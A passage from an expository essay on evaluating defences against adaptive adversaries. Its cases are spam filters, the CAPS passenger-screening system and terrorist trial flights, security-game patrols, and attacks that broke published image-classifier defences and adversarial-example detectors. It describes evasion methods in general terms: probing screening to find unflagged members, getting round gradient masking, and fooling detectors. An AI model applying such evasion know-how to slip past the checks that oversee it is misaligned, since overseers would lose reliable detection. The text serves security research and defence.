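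With an adversary, the new distribution depends on the method. A spammer who finds one wording that gets through can use it in every message, which may bring $\delta$ close to 1 and make the bound useless. New slang may make spam harder or easier to filter, but spammers keep the changes that help them. After an ordinary shift, the company can retrain the filter on recent messages and expect the improvement to last until people's habits change again, whereas retraining after an adversarial shift gives the spammers a new filter to study. Even publishing an estimate of where attacks are likely can lead attackers to go elsewhere, which is a problem for passenger screening.

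### Choosing before or after seeing the data

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which an analyst wants to learn something from a sample and an adversary may corrupt a limited fraction of it. An *oblivious* adversary has to choose the corruption before the sample is drawn, by replacing the true distribution with a similar one. An *adaptive* adversary sees the sample first and then decides what to change. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, asked whether seeing the sample makes the adversary any stronger.

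An oblivious adversary is already more demanding than a static test. A static test uses a single distribution that nobody chose to cause trouble. To withstand an oblivious adversary, an algorithm has to succeed on most samples for every permitted corruption of the distribution, including the worst one for that algorithm. An adaptive adversary changes the order of these conditions, so that for most samples, the algorithm has to succeed on every permitted corruption of that sample.

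Blanc and colleagues give an example in which it matters whether the adversary acts before or after seeing the data. Suppose an algorithm takes 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and outputs yes if the number of heads is divisible by 100, which happens about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary who can corrupt 1% of the data can make the coin slightly unfair before the tosses, but this barely changes how often the algorithm outputs yes. An adaptive adversary with the same 1% limit can alter 100 tosses after counting the heads. Reaching the nearest multiple of 100 takes at most 50 changes, and avoiding a multiple takes at most one, so this adversary can force either output every time.

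Yet seeing the sample gives the adversary almost no advantage against a large class of algorithms called *statistical query* algorithms. These use only averages over the data, such as the share of patients over sixty, and must tolerate small errors in those averages. Blanc and colleagues proved that if such an algorithm works against oblivious adversaries, it works about as well against adaptive ones, under all the standard kinds of corruption. The coin algorithm is outside this class because its answer depends on the exact count.

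They also proved that the adaptive and oblivious adversaries are effectively equal for every algorithm when the adversary can only add data points, though the algorithm may need a modification. In the modified version, the analyst collects a larger sample than the algorithm needs, lets the adversary add points to it, and runs the algorithm on a random part of the result. The adversary can study the whole sample but can't predict which points the analyst will keep. An earlier paper had described a method for selecting relevant variables that often fails against an adaptive adversary but succeeds against an oblivious one. The theorem implies that random subsampling would fix that method. Subsampling requires extra data, and Blanc and colleagues showed that the amount must grow, though only slowly, with the number of possible values a data point can take. In 2022 they left the general question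 open, including the case in which the adversary can only remove points.

So adaptation isn't always decisive, and randomness the adversary can't predict may cancel its advantage. But these theorems assume the adversary controls only a limited fraction of a large sample. A spammer writes the whole message, so the theorems don't support relying on a filter that has passed only a static test.

### One success and many failures

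A method is secure under a given threat model if it resists every attack the model allows. One successful attack disproves that, but failed attacks prove security only if the tester has tried every allowed attack. This is possible when the set of attacks is small. For example, a three-digit luggage lock has only 1,000 codes, so a tester can try them all and prove that no wrong code opens it. But the tester can't list every way of opening the lock without a code.

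Herley and van Oorschot connect this to the problem of induction: however many white swans people have seen, the next one may be black. They recommend the philosopher Karl Popper's test, which requires a scientific theory to risk being contradicted by some observation. A security claim with a clear threat model runs this risk.

An attack refutes a claim of robustness only if it falls within the threat model and really works. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that their successful attacks had not just exploited a flaw in the automatic scoring. If the claim is about a rate, such as "attacks succeed in fewer than 1% of cases", one success isn't enough to refute it.

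Herley also concluded in 2016 that observation can't disprove a claim that a precaution is necessary. Suppose a security officer says that a company will be insecure unless its staff change their passwords every 90 days. Disproving this would require an example of a company that doesn't follow the rule and is secure, but nobody can observe that a company is secure. The officer can credit the rule for every year without a break-in, and nobody can show otherwise. Precautions pile up because a new attack can be a reason to add one, but no observation can show that an old one was unnecessary.

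The officer could instead make a narrower claim, for example that the rule halves break-ins. Researchers could compare similar companies with and without the rule, or assign the rule at random, and the claim would fail if break-ins were equally common in both groups. This doesn't contradict Herley, who disputes the claim that a precaution is necessary for security, but it would help companies find and drop precautions that achieve nothing.

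Others, including Spring, Moore and Pym, object to making falsification the standard at all. Herley and van Oorschot concede that people can disagree about what counts as a falsification. Popper once called Darwinism untestable and later retracted the claim. A third possible reply is that cryptographers can prove security mathematically, without waiting for attacks to fail. Such a proof applies to a model, and checking whether a real system fits that model still requires observation.

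The first reply is the most useful for deciding whether to keep the 90-day rule, because it replaces an argument about what "secure" means with a count of break-ins. But the count covers only attackers who were active during the study, and they may change their methods once enough companies have dropped the rule.

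## Passenger screening and terrorism risk: when the adversary can observe the rule

Even if an airport keeps its screening rule secret, passengers can learn about it by seeing whom it selects. The Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed in 1999, had this weakness. As far as outsiders could tell, software at the check-in counter scored each passenger by comparing their history of ticket purchases with a secret profile based on past terrorists. It flagged the passengers with the highest scores on each flight, plus a few at random, for a total of 2% to 8% of passengers. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, staff responded to a flag only by scanning the passenger's checked luggage for explosives. Afterwards, they could also question the passenger, carry out a body search or send the passenger to a separate line.

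Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) pointed out in *Carnival Booth*, a university course paper, that people know when they have had this special treatment. A terrorist group can therefore send a member on a flight without a weapon to see whether staff single him out. If they do, the group tries somebody else. Once it finds a member who repeatedly gets through without being flagged, it sends him on the real attack. The group can do all this without learning what is in the profile.

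### Trial flights with numbers

Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly, while everyone else just walks through a metal detector. It can choose the whole 8% at random, or it can use a profile to choose 6% and pick the other 2% at random. Suppose also that the profile never changes and flags 60% of attackers who know nothing about it. Random selection picks up 2% of the 40% the profile misses, so 60.8% of these attackers face a thorough search, compared with 8% if the airport searches only at random.

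Now the group makes trial flights and sends only a member whom the profile has never flagged. On average it has to try two or three people to find one. The profile won't flag him on the day of the attack either, so his chance of a thorough search is 2%. With purely random searches, his chance is still 8%, because the group can't use trial flights to predict who will be searched next.

Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time and that ordinary screening does so 25% of the time. They called these figures arbitrary. Applying them to the example gives the following rates.

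| | Thorough search, no trial flights | Caught, no trial flights | Thorough search, after trial flights | Caught, after trial flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile plus 2% random | 60.8% | 55% | 2% | 26% |
| 8% random | 8% | 29% | 8% | 29% |

So the profile has a much lower fixed risk than random searching. Its adaptive risk is only three percentage points higher, because after trial flights nearly all the attackers face ordinary screening under either system. With these numbers, the profile would still catch more attackers unless about nine in ten of them came from groups that made trial flights. But the groups with the patience and money for trial flights may also be able to do the most harm. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite a Newsweek report that the September 11 hijackers had practiced on the same flights they later took over.

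CAPS compared passengers with the others on their flight, so a man with a middling score who wasn't flagged on one trial flight might still be flagged on the next flight. Chakrabarti and Strauss used a computer simulation to find out how many trial flights a group would need. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each setting, with 75 other passengers on each trial flight. The real scores were secret, so they tried a range of bell curves for them. In one, terrorists averaged 50 points out of 100 and other people 30. In another, which represented a very good profile, the averages were 70 and 20.

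If the group required four trial flights without a flag before an attack, CAPS caught fewer terrorists than random searching did, and if it required six, the profile was useless. The choice of curve made little difference, although a better profile would presumably force the group to try more people.

Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded that any system like CAPS is "bound to be less secure" than random searching. That conclusion is stronger than their results support, because their simulation assumed the group could always find another recruit. They defended the assumption by pointing to the variety among recent terrorists, who included a nineteen-year-old from a rich county in California.

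### What if the group can be put off?

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, built a model that could represent both the supporters of profiling and its critics. In their model, the profile flags a terrorist with probability $C$, and staff also search a share $r$ of unflagged passengers at random. Ordinary screening stops an armed terrorist with probability $p_1$, and the thorough search does so with probability $p_2$. An attack succeeds if the terrorist boards with the weapon, which has a probability of

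$$(1-C)(1-r)(1-p_1) + \big(C+(1-C)r\big)(1-p_2).$$

They also added a deterrence threshold $T$, the lowest chance of success at which the group will still attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss had in effect assumed that nothing would deter the group.

Trial flights can then reduce the danger. Martonosi and Barnett imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him, ordinary screening would stop him 20% of the time, the thorough search would stop him 85% of the time, and there are no random searches. Without a trial flight, his chance of success is

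$$0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 41\%,$$

so he attacks. If he makes a trial flight and the profile flags him, he learns that his chance is only 15% and gives up. If it doesn't flag him, he attacks with an 80% chance of success. The overall probability of a successful attack is now $0.4 \times 0.80$, or 32%. The trial flight has saved him from an attempt that would probably have failed, but it has also prevented some attacks that would have worked.

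This result depends heavily on the terrorist being alone. Suppose he has one partner, and the profile flags each of them independently. The chance that at least one of them is not flagged on a trial flight is $1-0.6^2$, or 64%, and the probability of a successful attack rises to 51%. So one extra recruit is enough to make trial flights worthwhile again. Martonosi and Barnett say similar examples exist for larger groups, but they doubt that the flags would be independent. If the intelligence services know that two people are connected, a flag for one makes a flag for the other more likely.

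Ordinary screening is also important in the model. When random searches are rare, the chance of stopping an attempt is roughly $p_1 + C(p_2-p_1)$. Martonosi and Barnett guessed that $C$ was 50%, $p_1$ 20% and $p_2$ 50%, which gives 35%. An airport could raise this to 40% by improving ordinary screening by five percentage points, as long as the thorough search improved by as much. That is plausible because the thorough search includes the ordinary one. Reaching 40% by improving the profile alone would require raising $C$ by about 17 points. Deterrence can add to the benefit, because some groups no longer try. If $T$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 75%, the same improvement in screening lowers the probability of a successful attack from 52% to 42%.

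Martonosi and Barnett judged that neither supporters nor critics of profiling had made a persuasive case. Supporters talked about identifying terrorists but hardly mentioned whether searches would find their weapons. On September 11, CAPS flagged six of the nineteen hijackers, and staff picked out three more because of problems with their travel documents, but all nineteen boarded. Critics had paid too little attention to deterrence. Martonosi and Barnett did not offer their conclusions as policy recommendations, because nobody knew the key numbers.

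But the two papers agree about ordinary screening. Chakrabarti and Strauss calculated that raising the success rate of ordinary screening from 25% to 40% would increase the random system's overall success rate from 29% to about 43%. A group can't avoid ordinary screening by choosing a different member, although it may find a way to beat the equipment, as happened with the body scanner.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

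The US Department of Homeland Security had a similar problem on a larger scale, because it had to decide which of many possible attacks to prepare for. It used *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method that originated in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. A common version multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. For an earthquake, the first probability is the chance that it occurs, which doesn't depend on who knows the estimate or what they do about it.

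In 2006 the department used the method to assess 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions. A National Research Council committee reviewed the work at the department's request and objected in 2008 that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee also found mathematical errors and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the deficiencies.

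Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic risk assessment in 2010 and considered expected damage a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, so estimating the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating that of a natural disaster or an engineering failure.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that a terrorist may act on the estimate. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the terrorist learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he picks the middle one. The two attacks the experts ranked highest now have no chance of happening, whereas a random guess that he didn't know about would be right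 one time in five.

Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem, because the terrorist may learn things the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, a terrorist can attempt plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. Plan B looks like the terrorist's better choice, so the standard analysis assigns a probability of 1 to the terrorist choosing it and recommends heavy protection against it.

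But suppose the terrorist can first find out whether plan B will work. He uses it if it will, which is 60% likely, and otherwise tries plan A. Heavy protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while light protection against both saves 576,000. The table gives the same comparison in expected deaths. Its last column adds two assumptions to Brown and Cox's example, that the terrorist also sees the defences and that he wants to kill as many people as possible.

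| Defence | Terrorist certain to choose B | Terrorist researches B first | Terrorist also sees the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 300,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the research could change the odds only a little, the terrorist would choose B whatever he found, and the standard recommendation would be right. Brown and Cox acknowledge this, but they argue that the defender can't tell which recommendation is right without considering what the terrorist might learn.

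Ezell objected in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts do take terrorists' knowledge into account. He also wrote that toy examples don't show that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale, and that the claim about random guesses came without proof. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take into account knowledge they don't have.

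They had given a hypothetical case in which attacks of type A had succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B 11%, so the defender seemed most vulnerable to A. But the terrorists knew that their elite members had carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary members nearly all of the B attacks. Elite members succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary members succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. If the defender strengthened its protection against A, the terrorists would switch to B, which had been about twice as likely as A to succeed for each group.

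Ezell had also mentioned a US military project for predicting international crises, which aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the project that found a naïve model could come close to this target by relying largely on past events. A model that only projects the present forward scores well while things stay the same but misses the start and end of every conflict.

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that attack probabilities work like those for earthquakes, and Brown and Cox provided several. They didn't show how often real assessments lead to bad decisions, and Ezell was right that toy examples can't show this. The comparison with random guessing follows from the five-attack example only if the terrorist knows the ranking and has a reason to avoid what it predicts. Brown and Cox also cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but it concerned experts'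 political forecasts in general, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts of terrorism.

### Working out the attacker's choice

In a *defender-attacker-defender* model, the analyst calculates the attacker's choice instead of asking experts for its probability. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three stages. The defender first chooses investments, such as a stock of vaccine, that are too large to hide. The attacker looks at them and chooses the attack that will do the most damage. The defender then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. In symbols, the defender solves

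$$\min_d\,\max_a\,\min_m\;\text{damage}(d,a,m),$$

where $d$ is the investment, $a$ the attack and $m$ the response. In Brown and Cox's example, a defender who reasoned this way would look at the last column of the table and protect lightly against both plans.

*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) applied two- and three-stage models of this kind to cases including the US petroleum reserve and the border patrol at Yuma, Arizona. Brown was therefore an advocate of one of the alternatives when he criticised the department's method. The models are deliberately pessimistic. If the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the defender does at least as well as the models predict. But the defender may spend money defending against an attack that nobody would attempt, and the models can't cover an attack the analysts haven't thought of.

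Many game-theoretic models also assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic because terrorists try to conceal theirs. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims and beliefs. A computer can then draw one set of aims and beliefs at random, work out which attack would best suit an attacker who held them, and repeat this many times. If hijacking is the best choice in 300 of 1,000 draws, the defender gives it a probability of 30%.

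Rios and Rios Insua illustrate the method with a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. The government thinks there is an 80% chance it faces one type of attacker and a 20% chance it faces another. An attacker's best choice depends on whether he expects marshals, so the government also has to model how he predicts its decision, and perhaps how he thinks it predicts his. The analyst stops when the government has no more information to add, then checks whether different assumptions would change the answer. The probability of an attack is now an output of the analysis, as the National Research Council wanted, but it still depends on guesses about what the attacker wants and believes.

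### Random patrols

A defender can also choose at random, so that the attacker can't predict the choice. Suppose one patrol boat has to protect an oil terminal and a ferry dock. A successful attack would do 10 units of damage at the terminal and 5 at the dock, and an attack always fails if the boat is there. If the boat always guards the terminal, the attacker goes to the dock and does 5 units of damage. If the defender flips a fair coin to decide where to send the boat, the attacker goes to the terminal, and the expected damage is again 5.

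Now let the boat guard the terminal with probability $p$. An attack on the terminal then has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$, and an attack on the dock has an expected cost of $5p$. Raising $p$ makes the terminal safer and the dock more exposed, so the defender does best when the two costs are equal:

$$10(1-p) = 5p, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The expected loss is then about 3.3 wherever the attacker strikes. This is a *security game*, in which the defender commits to odds and the attacker responds to them. Knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker as long as he doesn't know where the boat will be on the day. The random choice works like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. If the boat instead spent two days at the terminal and every third day at the dock, it would guard each place just as often, but an attacker who watched for a week could strike the terminal on the third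 day and cause a loss of 10.

The guarantee depends on the defender's estimates of the damage. If an attack on the dock would actually cause damage of 8, the expected loss there is about 5.3 with the same odds.

The game also helps explain the result for CAPS. A bomb is equally dangerous whoever carries it, so if a group can recruit anyone, it will send whichever kind of person the airport searches least. The airport then does best by choosing whom to search purely at random, with the same odds for everyone. A profile helps only to the extent that the group can't find members with low scores or gives up looking for them.

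The US Coast Guard has used random patrols of this kind in the port of Boston since April 2011. Computer scientists at the University of Southern California developed the scheduling system with Coast Guard staff (*PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012). It divides the port into nine patrol areas and uses outside risk analysts' estimates of how much harm an attack on each target would do. The developers assumed that attackers watch the patrols and are more likely, but not certain, to choose the targets that are better for them. The system calculates a probability for each patrol route and uses these probabilities to draw a schedule at random.

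The clearest evidence comes from patrol records. Before the change, patrols were rare on one day of the week and peaked on another, and boats visited some valuable targets often on some days and seldom on others. Afterwards, the quiet day disappeared and the more valuable areas consistently got more visits. This is direct evidence that the schedule had lost a pattern an attacker could have used.

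The evidence about attackers is weaker. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, but An and colleagues give no figures. Crews also filed their first documented reports of illicit activity, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or staff. But the team had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the random schedule may not have been the reason. The system's own users and developers judged it a success, and they didn't compare Boston with a port that had kept its old schedule.

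Even so, the Coast Guard extended the system. In 2016 it was in use in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston, according to Milind Tambe, one of its developers (cited in Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security*, 2016).

Some users in Boston doubted that the schedule was random because no patrol started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test. But if 60 patrols each start at a random hour, about two of the 24 hours will go unused on average. If the Coast Guard had adjusted the schedule until every hour appeared, an attacker who kept count could have worked out near the end of the test which hours were still to come.

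## Image classifiers: how published defences passed their tests and then failed

Hardly anybody attacks a patrolled port, so the Coast Guard can learn little from counting attacks. Researchers who study image classifiers, however, can attack a defence on a computer as often as they like. Since 2017 they have repeatedly attacked published defences that did well in their developers' tests, and worked out why those tests missed the weakness.

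An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and outputs a label such as "truck". An *adversarial example* is a picture that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier output a wrong label. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on neural networks in 2013, and many others then proposed defences. Most tested their defences on the public collections MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) or ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand categories).

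### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

In most of this research, the attacker has white-box access and may change every colour value in the picture, but only up to a limit $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{x'} L(f(x'),y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the correct label and $f$ the classifier. The loss $L$ increases as the classifier's output gets further from the correct label, and $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The maximum here is the same as in the formula for adaptive risk, except that the loss varies smoothly instead of being 0 or 1. The attacker can therefore tell whether a small change has helped, even if the classifier still gives the correct label.

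A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so nobody can try every combination of changes. The attacker instead calculates the *gradient*, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each number went up a little. The most common attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), repeats the step

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(f(x_i),y))\big).$$

Each step moves every number by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. "Proj" then pulls back any number that has gone past the limit. After tens or hundreds of steps, the attacker checks whether the label has changed.

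The usual score for a defence is its *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. If the attacker always found the best $x'$, robust accuracy would equal one minus the adaptive risk. A real attack may miss it, so the measured figure can be too high but not too low.

### How a defence can break the search

Suppose a classifier takes one number as input, the brightness $x$ of a picture on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates the score $x - 0.55$ and outputs "bright" if the score is positive and "dark" if it isn't. One dark picture has a brightness of 0.50, and an attacker may change it by up to 0.08. The attacker uses the score as the loss to increase. Its gradient is 1 everywhere, so the attacker raises the brightness in steps of 0.02, to 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, and the label changes to "bright".

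Now the developer adds a defence that rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth before the classifier calculates the score. Anything between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5, so the score in this range is −0.05 and the gradient is zero. PGD multiplies its step size by this gradient, so the picture stays at 0.50 however many steps the attacker allows. The score is flat everywhere except at the jumps between tenths, so PGD leaves nearly every picture unchanged. In a test that starts PGD from the original pictures, the defence looks almost perfect.

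Yet the defended classifier is just as easy to fool as the original, because rounding doesn't change the label of any picture, except possibly one with a brightness of exactly 0.55. A brightness above 0.55 rounds to at least 0.6 and still counts as bright, and one below 0.55 rounds to at most 0.5 and still counts as dark.

The rounded value is always close to $x$, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can use this. The attacker calculates the score with the real rounding but calculates the gradient as if rounding returned $x$ unchanged, which gives the rounding step a gradient of 1.

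| Step | Brightness | Rounded | Score | True gradient | Substitute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.6 | +0.05 | 0 | 1 |

Random guessing would also work. About 19% of the brightness values the attacker can reach are above 0.55, so 20 random guesses would include at least one such value 98% of the time.

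Researchers call this effect *gradient masking*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes real defences that worked this way. One group of developers had proposed five ways of transforming a picture before classifying it, including compressing it and rounding its colours to fewer levels. In the developers' tests, the best of the five had kept accuracy on ImageNet above 60%. Athalye and colleagues defeated the rounding and the compression with the substitution in the table, and the others with related methods. Their attacks reduced accuracy under the best of the five to 0%.

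### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017 most attempts to make networks label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and some researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked the ten detection methods in the first seven papers that proposed such detectors. They tested the methods against an attacker who didn't know there was a detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how the developers had trained it but couldn't see the finished detector.

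Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger general-purpose attack, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had expected, even when the attacker didn't know about them. One detector had caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

The fully informed attacker evaded all ten detectors. The main work was finding a loss that rewarded a picture for both fooling the classifier and getting past the detector. One detector had caught 98.5% of the digits altered by the stronger attack when the attacker did not know about it. The informed attacker succeeded against it every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool an undefended network.

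Another detector relied on a statistical difference between adversarial and ordinary pictures that turned out to be specific to MNIST. The digits in that collection are centred, so the pixels along the border are nearly always zero, and the usual attacks changed them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the borders aren't blank. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by avoiding the kinds of change it measured.

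The most resistant detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected a picture if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed, since the detector still caught 60% of their adversarial examples. They then wrote a new loss function to find pictures that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than usual, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". If they had stopped after the first informed attack, they would have reported that the defence was much stronger.

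### Nine defences from one conference

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined every defence in that year's accepted papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that was presented as secure against a white-box attacker but had no mathematical guarantee. There were nine, including one detection method that its developers had not really intended as a defence. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The team defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, within the threat model that each paper had set.

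Some defences masked the gradient with rounding and similar operations. Others passed the picture through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. A third group used randomness, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time it was computed. An attacker can deal with this by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step.

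One of the random defences randomly resized each picture and added a random border. Its developers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, which reduced its accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients. One appears in the brightness example, where random guessing does better than PGD, which should not happen if the gradient is useful. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is just as suspicious, because the white-box attacker could have used the same attack. They warned that their signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues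 (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some masked gradients produce none of the signs.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Developers began testing their defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas. Ten of the papers reported explicit adaptive attacks. The team circumvented all thirteen defences using techniques that were already well known.

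Some of the developers' own attacks were weak because they stopped too early. One defence combined several networks and trained them to disagree about the wrong labels. Its developers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after attacks of ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues gradually improved the attack.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Developers' attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
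| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

The developers had used several attacks, but most were closely related to PGD, so an obstacle that stopped one was likely to stop the others.

Other developers had tested their defences with attacks that had the wrong goal. One defence had a separate detector for each label and rejected a picture unless the detector for the predicted label accepted it. The developers' attack raised the scores of wrong-label detectors without concentrating on the one it had to fool, so it wasted part of the small change the attacker was allowed to make to each picture. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time and kept the best result for each picture. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, this cut robust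 accuracy from 30% to 11%.

In another case the masking came from the code. The program applied a function and later its inverse, which should have cancelled out but instead made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary steps and improving the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to under 5%. The developers' own results contained a clue, because they showed almost 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every value by half of its full range. Such an attacker can turn every picture the same plain grey, and no classifier can then be right much more than a tenth of the time, since there are ten possible labels.

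Another randomised defence blended each picture with random others. It seemed to keep 57% accuracy under attack because its developers ran several failed attacks and averaged the results. Averaging the gradient within a single attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers on breaking defences were partly responsible for the weak tests. Those papers usually presented only the final, successful attack, so readers copied it instead of learning how to design one for a new defence. Developers who fail to break their own defence also have little reason to keep trying, because the failure looks like the result they hoped for.

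These counts don't show what share of all defences would fail, because the thirteen were chosen for variety. Several also kept some accuracy after the attack, and Tramèr and colleagues say some of the underlying ideas may still be useful. The three re-evaluations weren't independent, because Nicholas Carlini worked on all of them. But twelve of the thirteen development teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and an attack can be checked by running it.

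### Training on the attacker's best response

One of the nine defences from 2018 held up much better than the rest. *Adversarial training*, in the form that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) developed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, makes the attack part of the training. It looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

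where $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the picture. Like the defender in the terrorism models, the developer chooses in the expectation that the attacker will respond as damagingly as possible.

For each small batch of pictures, the training program runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered pictures. Since the program runs a new attack after every adjustment, the network can't succeed just by learning to recognise a fixed set of adversarial examples. A theorem from optimisation shows that, for smooth functions, an adjustment based on the worst change also reduces the worst-case loss. PGD only approximates the worst change, so the theorem gives a reason to expect the procedure to work but doesn't guarantee it.

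The evidence that it works comes from later attacks. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the developers' claims, and their attacks left about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two years later, a stronger set of attacks reduced the accuracy of a network with this defence from a reported 47% to 44%. That is a small loss compared with the defences whose accuracy fell to zero, although the network still mislabels more than half of the attacked pictures.

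The attack used in training has to be strong. Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. Its developers trained their network on an attack they had designed and reported 80% accuracy. But the encoding had weakened that attack, so the network had learned to resist only the weakened version. Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

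Even training against a strong attack protects a network mostly against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained against small changes to every value gains only limited protection against attacks whose size is measured in another way. Changing a few pixels completely would exceed the 8-out-of-255 limit, so robust accuracy under that limit is little evidence that the network can resist such an attack.

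### A standard set of attacks

If developers can't be relied on to attack their own defences well, they could all run the same strong attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced such a set, *AutoAttack*. It contains two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and a random search that doesn't use gradients. The settings are the same for every defence, and a picture counts as correctly labelled only if all four attacks fail on it. The 44% figure for the adversarially trained network comes from AutoAttack.

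The variety of attacks matters because each one can fail badly on some networks. For example, if a developer multiplies all of a network's internal scores by a thousand, its labels stay the same, but the usual loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One version of PGD in AutoAttack uses a loss that doesn't depend on this scale. It reduced one defence's accuracy to 0%, while PGD with the usual loss left it at 89%.

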